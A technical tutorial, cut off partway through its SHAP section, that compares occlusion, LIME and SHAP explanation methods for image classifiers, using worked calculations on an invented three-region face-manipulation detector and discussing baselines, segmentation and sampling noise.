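# Comparing LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and other post-hoc explanation methods for image classifiers

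## What an explanation map says about an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as breeds of dog, or "genuine" and "manipulated" for a photograph of a face. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture scored as it did. Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain the score by marking the parts of the image that influenced it, without changing the trained classifier. LIME fits a simple surrogate model, SHAP applies a rule from game theory for sharing credit, and Grad-CAM follows gradients through the network.

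Post-hoc explanation methods for image classifiers usually produce an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number and is drawn as a heatmap over the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "attribution" only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features, and "explanation" for a wider group that also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. An attribution map is local, so a map showing that a detector responded to the mouth in one face does not show what the detector will do with the next face.

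### From pixels to a score

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. The network is small by later standards but has the usual parts. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values at each pixel. The first layer slides 96 filters over the picture in steps of two pixels. Each filter has a 7 by 7 grid of learned weights for each colour. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, and a rectifier sets any negative sum to zero. The results from one filter form a feature map, which has high values where the picture contains the pattern the filter matches. Pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 cells.

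Each later layer repeats these operations on the feature maps of the layer below and detects more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth. By then the network has 256 maps of only 6 by 6 cells, which preserve position only coarsely. The remaining layers unroll those 9,216 values into one list and combine them into a single number per class, called the logit.

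A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zₖ is the logit of class k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Only differences between logits matter here. Logits of 5 and 2 give the first class a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 105 and 102.

### What moved the score, where the object is, what is true

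An attribution method addresses only the question of what moved a particular model's score. Suppose a detector gives a photograph of a face a score of 0.90 for "manipulated", and the heatmap is brightest over the mouth. Readers might conclude that the pixels of the mouth raised the score, that the bright patch outlines the manipulated area, or that somebody altered the mouth. Only the first conclusion is about what moved the score, and the other two answer different questions.

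Researchers have long read explanation maps as outlines of objects. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed maps of a class score's sensitivity to the pixels of an image, then used them to segment objects, although the network had not been trained on outlines. This works when a classifier relies on most of the object. Zeiler and Fergus published cases in which it relied on something narrower. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph of people and a dog, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, while the correct-class probability depended on the dog. A map that covered the entire car would have done well on localisation, which is how closely the bright areas match a region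 that people have marked, but poorly on faithfulness, which is how accurately the map shows what the classifier used.

An explanation can describe a model accurately without describing the world accurately, as an example outside imaging shows. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict five-year mortality from four measurements, leaving out body mass index. One attribution method assigned body mass index no importance because the model never received it. Another assigned it some importance because it correlates with measurements the model did receive. Chen and colleagues defend both methods, the one that follows correlations for a biologist looking for causes and the one that follows the model for someone who must account for its decision. Someone explaining a detector's output also has to account for a model's decision, so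 the map should follow the model. If the detector has learned to respond to compression artefacts around lips, a faithful map will correctly highlight the mouth even on an unaltered face.

### The target score

Covert and colleagues show that 26 published methods, including LIME and SHAP, differ in only three respects: how they remove part of the input, which model output they observe, and how they summarize the results as one number per part. An analyst who accepts the software's defaults is also making these three choices.

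An explanation map explains a target score, which is specified by a class and a scale. The class can be one that the classifier did not predict. For example, one can ask what supported "genuine" in an image that the detector called manipulated. With many classes, the answers for different classes can differ a great deal. The scale is usually the logit or the probability, and the literature has not settled which is better. Sarpong and Commey define the target as the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023) make a qualified case for the probability in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*

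Their argument starts from the gradient, the rate at which a score changes with a small change in a pixel or activation x. Rearranged, their formula for the gradient of a probability reads

∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ (∂zₖ/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x).

The probability of class k responds to x only as far as x moves the logit of class k differently from the logits of its rivals. A change that raises every logit equally affects the logit of class k but not its probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this in an attack that adds the same quantity to every logit, where the quantity depends strongly on a single corner of the last pooling layer. The altered network returns exactly the same probabilities, but its logit-based Grad-CAM maps are badly distorted, while maps based on the probability do not change. A milder form of the problem occurs without an attack. In *CAMs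 as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a logit-based Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer dog in the same photograph, and switching to the probability subtracts the dog's contribution.

The same formula also shows a drawback of using probabilities. When pₖ is close to 1, every other class's pⱼ is close to 0, so the sum is also close to 0 and the map is faint or noisy. Lerma and Lucas therefore advise using logits for methods that have this problem, including Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that accumulate gradients along a path of intermediate images. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that results from gradient-based methods fluctuate significantly between the two scales. Anyone investigating why two maps differ should first check that they explain the same quantity.

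### Units and baseline

The units are the pieces of the image that receive a number. Single pixels often work poorly as units. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), a study of networks that search telescope images for gravitational lenses, notes that hiding one pixel has a negligible effect on the score. It uses rings five pixels wide instead, because the appearance of a lens varies with distance from its centre. Other methods use square patches, superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) or the cells of a feature map. A 6 by 6 grid over a picture 224 pixels wide has cells about 37 pixels wide, and smoothing the final map adds no finer detail. Larger units give stronger effects, but the map cannot separate features that fall inside the same unit, such as the lips and the chin.

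Hiding a unit is a harder problem because a classifier must receive a full image, so the hidden pixels need a replacement, called the baseline. The baseline can be black, grey, a blur, the regional mean, or content painted in by a generative model. A good baseline would remove the evidence in a region without adding any of its own. The mask records which units are visible and which are hidden.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested how far common fills meet the first half of that requirement. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and used a classifier to identify the species. The classifier was right on 92.3% of the intact photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out, and 8.9% with the hole inpainted. Blur and grey preserve the silhouette, which is enough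 to identify some birds. Accuracy was lowest with random noise, at 4.4%, but low accuracy can also mean that the noise misled the classifier, so accuracy alone does not rank the fills.

When part of an image is masked, a convolutional network can respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the pixels left visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) named this effect missingness bias. In its example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classifies a picture of a flatworm as "crossword" or "jigsaw puzzle" when patches are blanked out, regardless of which patches are missing. Agarwal and Nguyen report that the class probability for a freight car fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey patch hid part of the car, and to 0.003 when the car stayed in view and random pieces of the background turned grey. They attribute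 the larger drop to the image looking unnatural. Masking is awkward to use with a detector of manipulated faces, because a grey rectangle over a mouth is itself a crude manipulation.

No fill is neutral for every model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) fed several standard baselines to a ResNet-50V2 as input images, and the network predicted a class with a high score for some of them. Inpainting gives more natural pictures but can rebuild the content that the analyst meant to remove, which makes it hard to separate the inpainter's influence from the classifier's. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) collects comparisons in which the map changed with the baseline, including one that found the all-zero (black) image unreliable and concluded that the choice must depend on the task. An analyst can therefore run the baseline image through the classifier, record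 its score, and try a second baseline to see whether the map changes.

### Occlusion on a face with three regions

In an invented example, a detector returns the probability that a face is manipulated, and the units are the mouth, the eyes and the background. These three regions allow eight possible masks, and the detector scores the image under each one.

| Regions shown | "Manipulated" score |
|---|---|
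| None | 0.10 |
| Mouth | 0.70 |
| Eyes | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.10 |
| Mouth and eyes | 0.90 |
| Mouth and background | 0.70 |
| Eyes and background | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The baseline score, with none of the image shown, is 0.10. Showing the complete image raises the score to 0.90, so the image adds 0.80.

Occlusion is the simplest way to share that out. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it to find out whether their network recognised objects or merely their surroundings: they moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, where u(S) is the score with the set of regions S visible and D is the set of all regions, the attribution of region i is

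aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i).

The procedure scores the full image, hides one region, scores the image again, records the drop, then restores the region and moves on to the next. It is model-agnostic because it only requires submitting images and reading scores. Each region requires one extra query. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 29-by-29-pixel patch in steps of three pixels, which gave 66 positions in each direction and 4,356 masked images for one map. Patch size also affects the map. The appendix to the original *Grad-CAM* paper (2016) compares patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a fair compromise between sharpness and smoothness. It also notes that hiding a region sometimes raises the score, which may indicate that the region shows a competing class.

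For the face, hiding the mouth lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, so the mouth receives 0.30. Hiding only the eyes lowers the score to 0.70, so the eyes receive 0.20. Hiding only the background doesn't change the score, so the background receives 0.

These add up to 0.50, but the full image raises the score 0.80 above the baseline. The sum falls short because the mouth and the eyes carry overlapping evidence. Shown alone, the mouth raises the baseline score by 0.60 and the eyes raise it by 0.50, for a total of 1.10, but together they raise it by only 0.80, so the overlap is 0.30. When occlusion hides one region, the other still supplies the shared evidence, so neither receives credit for it. The size of the shortfall depends partly on the scale. In log-odds (the difference between the detector's two logits), the occlusion values are 1.79 for the mouth and 1.35 for the eyes, together about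 71% of the total rise, compared with 62.5% on the probability scale.

Occlusion can miss important features entirely when they are redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so occlusion assigns zero importance to each. The plain gradient is also zero. Searching for the smallest region that preserves the score doesn't solve the problem. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested one such method, Extremal Perturbation, on images constructed with two patches that were each sufficient on their own. The method tended to credit one patch and ignore the other.

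Many later methods are designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the target score minus the baseline score. For this face, they would have to divide the remaining 0.30 between the mouth and the eyes. The table doesn't determine the split, and surrogate, game-theoretic and gradient methods use different rules for it.

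## Running LIME on an image

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses regression to attribute a classifier's score to regions of the image. It hides random combinations of regions, records the target score for each combination, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible. A region's coefficient in that model is its attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier, and released a Python package for it.

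### From photograph to coefficients

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels. The package uses quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with three colour values and two position values. Quickshift links each pixel to a neighbour in a denser part of that space, and pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form one superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, counted an average of about 60 superpixels in the photographs they tested.

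The package then draws 1,000 masks. Each mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per superpixel. The first mask shows the whole image, and in the rest each superpixel has an even chance of staying visible. For every mask, the package rebuilds the image with each hidden superpixel filled in its own mean colour and runs the classifier on the result. It uses the same set of classifier outputs to fit a separate linear model for each class being explained, which by default are the five that score highest on the original image.

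Before the fit, LIME gives each masked image a weight that falls with its distance from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where x is the original image, z is the masked image, D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls. The explanation is the linear model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

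The sum runs over the masked images, z′ is the mask that produced z, f(z) is the target score and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the 2016 paper, the penalty is zero for a model with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. An exact search for the best K superpixels is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

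The package departs from the paper in almost every setting.

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift with kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2 |
| Masks | Draw the number of visible superpixels uniformly, then pick which ones | Keep each superpixel with probability 0.5 |
| Fill | Grey | Mean colour of each superpixel |
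| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine distance between masks |
| Regression | Lasso selection of K superpixels, then least squares | Ridge regression on all superpixels, with penalty 1 |

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero without removing any, so the default explanation is not sparse. The package also uses a slightly different kernel formula, exp(−D²/2w²), with a width w of 0.25, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.35 in the paper's formula.

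Other LIME packages have their own defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original package, uses 5,000 samples and a kernel width of 25. DEEL-AI's version uses 150 samples and Euclidean distance with a kernel width of 45, and doubles the ridge penalty. The R port from tidymodels aims for 50 superpixels and fills the hidden ones with grey. "LIME with default settings" therefore identifies a procedure only if the package and version are also given.

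In the last step, the package by default outlines the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, up to five, and omits the numbers, so a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.003 gets the same outline as one with 0.3. The shading in the original package does not follow a segment's weight either, according to the developers of VisuaLIME, another implementation. An analyst should export the coefficients and draw them on a scale with a marked zero, including the negative ones, which mark regions that lowered the score.

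### The face with three regions

We can work through the three-region face from the previous section by hand, because it has only eight possible masks and they already have scores. The cosine distance between the full image and a mask with k of d regions visible is 1 − √(k/d). With a width of 0.25, the full image has weight 1, each mask with two visible regions has weight 0.764, each mask with one has 0.240, and the empty mask has 0.0003.

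Plain weighted least squares, with each of the eight masks counted once, gives these results.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.288 |
| Mouth | 0.369 |
| Eyes | 0.269 |
| Background | −0.002 |

LIME gives the mouth and the eyes more credit than occlusion, which gave them 0.30 and 0.20, because its regression includes masks in which one is visible without the other. It also gives the background slightly negative credit, although the background never changes the score. This happens because the linear model has no term for the overlap between mouth and eyes, and the fit assigns some of the resulting error to the background.

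The intercept and the three coefficients add up to 0.924, while the detector's score for the full image is 0.90. The coefficients alone add up to 0.636, but the full image scores 0.80 above the baseline, so completeness fails in both comparisons. The objective doesn't require the fitted model to match the original score, and the empty mask has so little weight that the intercept can be 0.288 even though the true baseline score is 0.10.

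The coefficients depend on the kernel width. As the width approaches zero, only the full image and the masks with one hidden region carry weight, and the coefficients approach the occlusion values of 0.30 and 0.20. They approach 0.45 and 0.35 as the width grows and all eight masks become equally weighted. Cosine distances between masks never exceed 1, so a width of 25, DIANNA's default, already weights the masks almost equally. For the same face, the mouth's coefficient would be 0.37 with the original package and 0.45 with a wrapper that uses DIANNA's default.

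The ridge penalty has a larger effect when there are few samples. With 1,000 draws spread evenly over the eight masks, it lowers the mouth's weight only from 0.369 to 0.365, but with eight draws it would lower the weight to 0.155.

### What the coefficients estimate

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out mathematically what LIME converges to as the number of samples grows. For a very wide kernel the result is simple. The coefficient of superpixel j is

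βⱼ = 2 (E[f | j visible] − E[f]),

twice the difference between the average score when j is visible and the average score over all masks. In other words, it is the average effect of showing j while a random half of the rest of the picture is missing. LIME also handles the redundant network from the previous section, where either of two inputs gave the full output and occlusion credited neither: the formula gives each input 0.5.

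The explanation this procedure produces is only loosely "local". With 60 superpixels and a coin flip for each, about 95% of the masks hide between 23 and 37 superpixels, and a mask that hides six or fewer will practically never occur in 1,000 draws. The kernel gives these typical masks weights between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the linear model describes how the classifier behaves when about half the image is hidden. The 2016 paper draws the number of visible superpixels uniformly, which would place about one mask in ten within six superpixels of the original. A user of the package can stay closer to the original by hiding fewer superpixels. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies networks that model people's judgments of whether an image is authentic, kept each superpixel with probability 0.7 and drew 1,200 masks per image.

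For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui obtained an exact result at any kernel width:

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ),

where the sum runs over the pixels u in superpixel j, λᵤ is the classifier's weight for the pixel, ξᵤ is the pixel's value and ξ̄ᵤ is the value of the fill. Real classifiers are not linear, but a smooth one can be roughly linear between the image and its filled version. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore replaced λᵤ with the gradient averaged along a straight path between the two, which turns the formula into integrated gradients, a pixel-gradient method, summed over each superpixel.

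They tested the resemblance on 1,000 images per model by comparing the five superpixels with the highest positive values under each method. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on 32-by-32 images and 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same images. On full-sized photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Random choice would give about 0.05. At 0.35, two or three of the five superpixels typically match. The coefficients differed considerably even where the lists agreed.

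The equivalence holds only if the score varies smoothly with the pixels, the path ends at the same fill that LIME used, and LIME has enough samples for its coefficients to stabilize. A random forest has a gradient of zero everywhere, so integrated gradients returns zero while LIME can still return useful coefficients. For a deep convolutional network, the theory supports treating the two maps as related, but not as interchangeable.

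### Choosing the superpixels

Segmentation happens before the classifier sees a single masked image, and no number of samples will separate features that share a superpixel.

Cutting the image too finely causes a different problem. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that returns 1 when every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape crosses p superpixels, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ under a wide kernel, which is 0.5 for two superpixels, 0.25 for three and 0.06 for five. Splitting the shape across five superpixels therefore reduces the sum of their coefficients from 1 to about 0.31, although the detector has not changed. The coefficients also don't depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains, so one that contains a corner gets the same coefficient as one that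 contains the rest.

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) measured how much the segmentation algorithm matters. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria parasites in photographs of blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test images. They chose 100 infected cells, each with a single visible parasite, and marked the relevant area by hand. For the 85 cells that the network classified correctly, they compared the marked area with LIME's highest-ranked superpixel.

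| Segmentation algorithm | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the default quickshift to maximise this index, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.89 reflects the tuning much more than differences between the algorithms. The index measures localisation, so a high value does not show that the network used the entire parasite. Compact-Watershed cuts an image into small pieces of even size, which suits a small round parasite, but Schallner and colleagues expected it to do worse on large, uneven features. Their results are good evidence that the default segmentation should be checked before use, but they only weakly support any particular replacement.

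Quickshift doesn't let the user set the number of superpixels directly. According to pydocs' *quickshift* reference page, raising the kernel size or the maximum distance gives fewer superpixels, and raising the ratio gives colour more influence relative to position. SLIC takes the desired number as a parameter. Felzenszwalb's algorithm produces superpixels of very different sizes. This is a problem because the package uses cosine distance, which depends only on how many superpixels a mask hides, so hiding one tiny superpixel gives the same distance as hiding one that covers half the picture. VisuaLIME's *image segmentation* guide recommends computing distances between the images themselves in that case.

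An analyst can check the segmentation by drawing the superpixel boundaries over the photograph before running anything else, then repeating the explanation with a coarser and a finer segmentation. A finding such as "the mouth raised the score" should hold under both. An analyst who already knows which regions matter to the question can draw them by hand in LIMEcraft, a version of LIME with an interactive interface. For the face, this would guarantee that the mouth is one unit, but it would also build the analyst's expectations into the map. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the segmentation problem in document images, where the defaults also need checking.

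### The fill and what it leaves behind

Painting a superpixel in its own mean colour looks less jarring than painting it grey, but it removes only the variation inside the superpixel. If a linear classifier gives the same weight to every pixel in a superpixel, it responds to the region's overall brightness. The differences ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ in the formula for linear classifiers then cancel, and the coefficient is exactly zero even if the region accounts for the entire score.

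Replacing a smooth region, such as a patch of clear sky or evenly lit cheek, with its mean colour hardly changes the image, so the region's coefficient will be close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. If a detector responds to unnaturally smooth skin, the fill could even add evidence of manipulation and make the coefficient negative. The usual baseline checks are to score the completely filled image and to try a second fill. These reveal most of these cases, but filling with a fixed colour brings back the artificial edges that cause missingness bias.

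Agarwal and Nguyen built LIME-G to avoid both the leftover evidence and the artificial edges. It uses a generative inpainter to fill the hidden superpixels with plausible content and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. They reported that the masked images looked more realistic and that the maps were more robust to changes in LIME's settings. But LIME's masks make hidden content easier for an inpainter to rebuild, because they scatter small holes over half the picture and leave visible superpixels around them. If the inpainter rebuilds a hidden mouth, the score barely changes and the mouth's coefficient falls towards zero. Anyone using LIME-G should check a dozen inpainted images to make sure the hidden content is gone.

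### Too few samples

Two runs of LIME on the same image can outline different superpixels. LIME samples masks at random, and on photographs almost none of them are close to the original image. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant masks less weight. This weighting reduces the error from distant masks but does not add nearby ones.

A rough calculation shows how large the noise can be. Suppose the linear model's errors in predicting the classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and all masks count equally. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of each coefficient is then 2 × 0.2/√1000, or about 0.013. A rise of 0.80 in the score, spread evenly over 60 superpixels, would also give each one a coefficient of 0.013. Only superpixels with coefficients several times the average can be distinguished from noise, so the fourth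 and fifth outlines in a default display may well be random. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved a bound on the number of samples that guarantees a stable result, but it contains the factor exp(4/w²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default kernel width w, so the bound is too large to use for planning a run. It does indicate that more superpixels and a narrower kernel make stability harder to reach.

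The practical test is to repeat the run with perhaps ten different random seeds and report the mean and spread of each coefficient. Each run should use the same precomputed segmentation, because the package's random state also seeds quickshift, which adds a little noise to break ties. Otherwise, changing the seed can change the superpixels as well as the masks. Fixing the seed makes a single map reproducible, which is useful for a record, but doesn't make it more accurate.

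Several variants of LIME address its instability between runs. S-LIME (2021) uses a statistical test to decide when it has drawn enough samples. GLIME (2023) builds the weighting into how it samples masks, so fewer samples go to masks with little weight. Both can make runs more consistent, but they don't fix a bad segmentation or a misleading fill, so runs that agree may still share the same error.

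### When a linear model does not fit

Even with unlimited samples, the linear model can describe the classifier poorly. For example, when the shape detector's shape crosses five superpixels, hiding any one of them drops the score from 1 to 0. Under equal weights, the best linear model gives each of the five a coefficient of 0.06 and explains only 16% of the variation in the scores. The map would be faint and stable across seeds, and it would not show that all five regions were necessary.

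This shows up in the weighted R² that the package returns, which is the share of the weighted variation in scores that the linear model explains. The package also returns the linear model's prediction for the original image, which the analyst can compare with the classifier's actual score. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended estimating the faithfulness of the fit and presenting it with the explanation, but the default picture omits it. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* does better by computing a locality-weighted fit for every image and interpreting each LIME map in light of it.

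A high weighted R² indicates a good fit only for the masks that had substantial weight. For the three-region face, the weighted R² is 0.92, but when only the background is visible, the linear model predicts 0.286 and the detector's score is 0.10. A low weighted R² means that the regions interact strongly or that their boundaries are in the wrong place. The analyst can then try other superpixels, hide less of the image at a time, or test the important regions together and separately, as in the eight-row table for the face.

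LIME cannot explain some rules, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which cannot be explained by the presence or absence of particular superpixels. Every superpixel has the sepia tone, and mean-colour fill preserves it, so all 1,000 masked images would get nearly the same score. The coefficients would all be close to zero, but the default display could still outline five superpixels because even tiny coefficients have signs. With grey fill, the score might fall as the sepia area shrank, which would spread the credit over the whole picture and suggest that the subject of the photograph mattered. Printing the range of the 1,000 scores would reveal the problem with mean-colour fill, and converting the photograph to neutral tones and scoring it again would test the rule directly.

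## Running SHAP on an image

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a classifier's score among regions or pixels using the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an image, the players are the regions, and the payoff is the rise in the target score from the baseline to the full image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed how the rule relates to LIME and several other attribution methods. SHAP now refers to several procedures that require different kinds of access to the network and can give different numbers for the same image.

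### The Shapley value

Suppose we reveal an image one region at a time, in random order, and credit each region with the change in score when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the notation used for occlusion, with n regions,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out i. The second bracket is the effect of revealing region i when the regions in S are already visible. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those regions come before i.

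In the three-region face, revealing the mouth raises the score by 0.60 if the eyes are still hidden and by 0.30 if they are visible. The mouth comes before the eyes in half of the six orders, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The eyes add 0.50 or 0.20, so their value is 0.35. The background never changes the score and receives 0. The three values add up to 0.80, the full rise above the baseline.

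Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods whose explanation is a constant plus one number for each visible feature, only the Shapley value has three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness requires any feature absent from the original input to have an attribution of zero. It rules out nothing for images, because every region is present in the original photograph. Consistency compares two classifiers. If revealing a region raises the second classifier's score by at least as much as the first's, whichever other regions are visible, then the region's attribution must not be lower for the second classifier.

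### Three answers from the same eight scores

Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value all draw on the same table of eight scores for the face.

| Region | Occlusion | LIME, default kernel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.30 | 0.369 | 0.45 |
| Eyes | 0.20 | 0.269 | 0.35 |
| Background | 0 | −0.002 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.636 | 0.80 |

The answers differ in how they treat the 0.30 of evidence that the mouth and the eyes share. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, describe an interaction index that measures this overlap. For the mouth and the eyes it averages

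u(both) − u(mouth) − u(eyes) + u(neither)

with the background visible and hidden. Here it is −0.30, and a negative value means that the two regions are partly redundant.

Occlusion subtracts the whole 0.30 from what the mouth and the eyes each add when shown alone. The Shapley value subtracts half of it from each. LIME subtracts 0.231 from each, because its default kernel gives more weight to masks near the full image, in which the other region is usually visible. Occlusion's value of 0.30 for the mouth is still the correct measure of how far the score would fall with only the mouth hidden.

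LIME with a very wide kernel also gives 0.45 and 0.35 for this face, but only because no more than two regions interact. The two methods differ on the five-superpixel shape detector from the previous section. Wide-kernel LIME gave each superpixel about 0.06, but each has a Shapley value of 0.20 because each is equally likely to appear last and complete the shape.

### Avoiding 2⁵⁰ masks

The formula needs a score for every possible mask. An image with 50 superpixels has 2⁵⁰ masks, about 1.1 quadrillion. A classifier scoring 1,000 images a second would take about 36,000 years to score them all.

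The simplest estimate averages each region's contribution over a random sample of orders. In the face example, the mouth contributes either 0.60 or 0.30 depending on the order, so the standard error after 100 orders is 0.015. With 50 regions, each order takes about 50 queries, so 100 orders take about 5,000. Four other approximations are more common for images.

| Variant | Access needed | Units | Baseline | Error |
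|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Scores only | Superpixels or patches | Fixed fill or background images | Random, from the choice of masks |
| Partition SHAP | Scores only | Rectangles, as small as the budget allows | Usually one fixed fill | No random error for a fixed tree and fill, but blocks stay coarse |
| Deep SHAP | Layers and activations | Pixels, by colour channel | Reference image or average input | No random error for a fixed reference, but an approximation at each layer |
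| Gradient SHAP | Gradients at the input | Pixels, by colour channel | Images drawn from a background set | Random, from the baselines and the points between |

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP works like LIME but weights the masks differently. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of the linear model are the exact Shapley values if the fit covers every mask, has no penalty for complexity, and gives mask S the weight

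π(S) = (n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty mask and the full mask. The software replaces those weights with two constraints,

φ₀ = u(∅) and φ₀ + Σφᵢ = u(D),

so the model must match the baseline score and the original score exactly. For the face, each of the other six masks has weight 1/3, and the regression returns 0.45, 0.35 and 0.

With 50 regions, Kernel SHAP's weights favour masks that are nearly empty or nearly full. The 100 masks with exactly one region visible or exactly one hidden carry 23% of the total weight, and LIME's coin flips almost never produce them. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) used Kernel SHAP with 50 SLIC superpixels and 1,024 masks, which is enough to include all 100 and leave 924 for masks with 2 to 48 regions visible.

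Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with random-order sampling on two decision trees, one using all 10 input features and one using 3 out of 100. Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer queries, especially when they added a lasso penalty. Both trees are easier cases than a convolutional network classifying a photograph. The lasso penalty can also give a region a value of zero when the region had a small effect.

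The baseline also affects how much computation SHAP needs. If the analyst supplies 50 background images, the software scores each mask 50 times, once with each image behind it, and averages the scores. A run with 1,024 masks then takes 51,200 queries. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) instead fills hidden regions with the average of 50 random images, which needs only one query per mask. This shortcut gives the same result only if the score of the average image equals the average of the scores, as it would for a linear model. Even with the shortcut, the paper's experiment took roughly an hour per 1,000 samples to estimate a matrix of Shapley contributions for EfficientNet-B0.

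Pelegrina and colleagues reduce the number of queries by assuming that only small groups of regions interact. If at most two regions interact at a time, 50 superpixels require 1,275 parameters instead of 2⁵⁰. The assumption holds exactly for the three-region face but fails for the shape detector, whose output depends on all five superpixels together.

### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP replaces the fixed segmentation with a tree of rectangles. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then cuts the halves in half, and concentrates on the parts that matter. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, set out the calculation. To split a block T into T₁ and T₂ while a set Q is visible, the algorithm gives T₁ the credit

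½[u(Q ∪ T₁) − u(Q)] + ½[u(Q ∪ T₁ ∪ T₂) − u(Q ∪ T₂)].

This is the two-player Shapley value, and T₂ receives the rest. The first split requires two new queries, one with only the left half visible and one with only the right. The algorithm then splits the block with the most credit and repeats this until its budget runs out. It divides each unsplit block's credit equally among its pixels.

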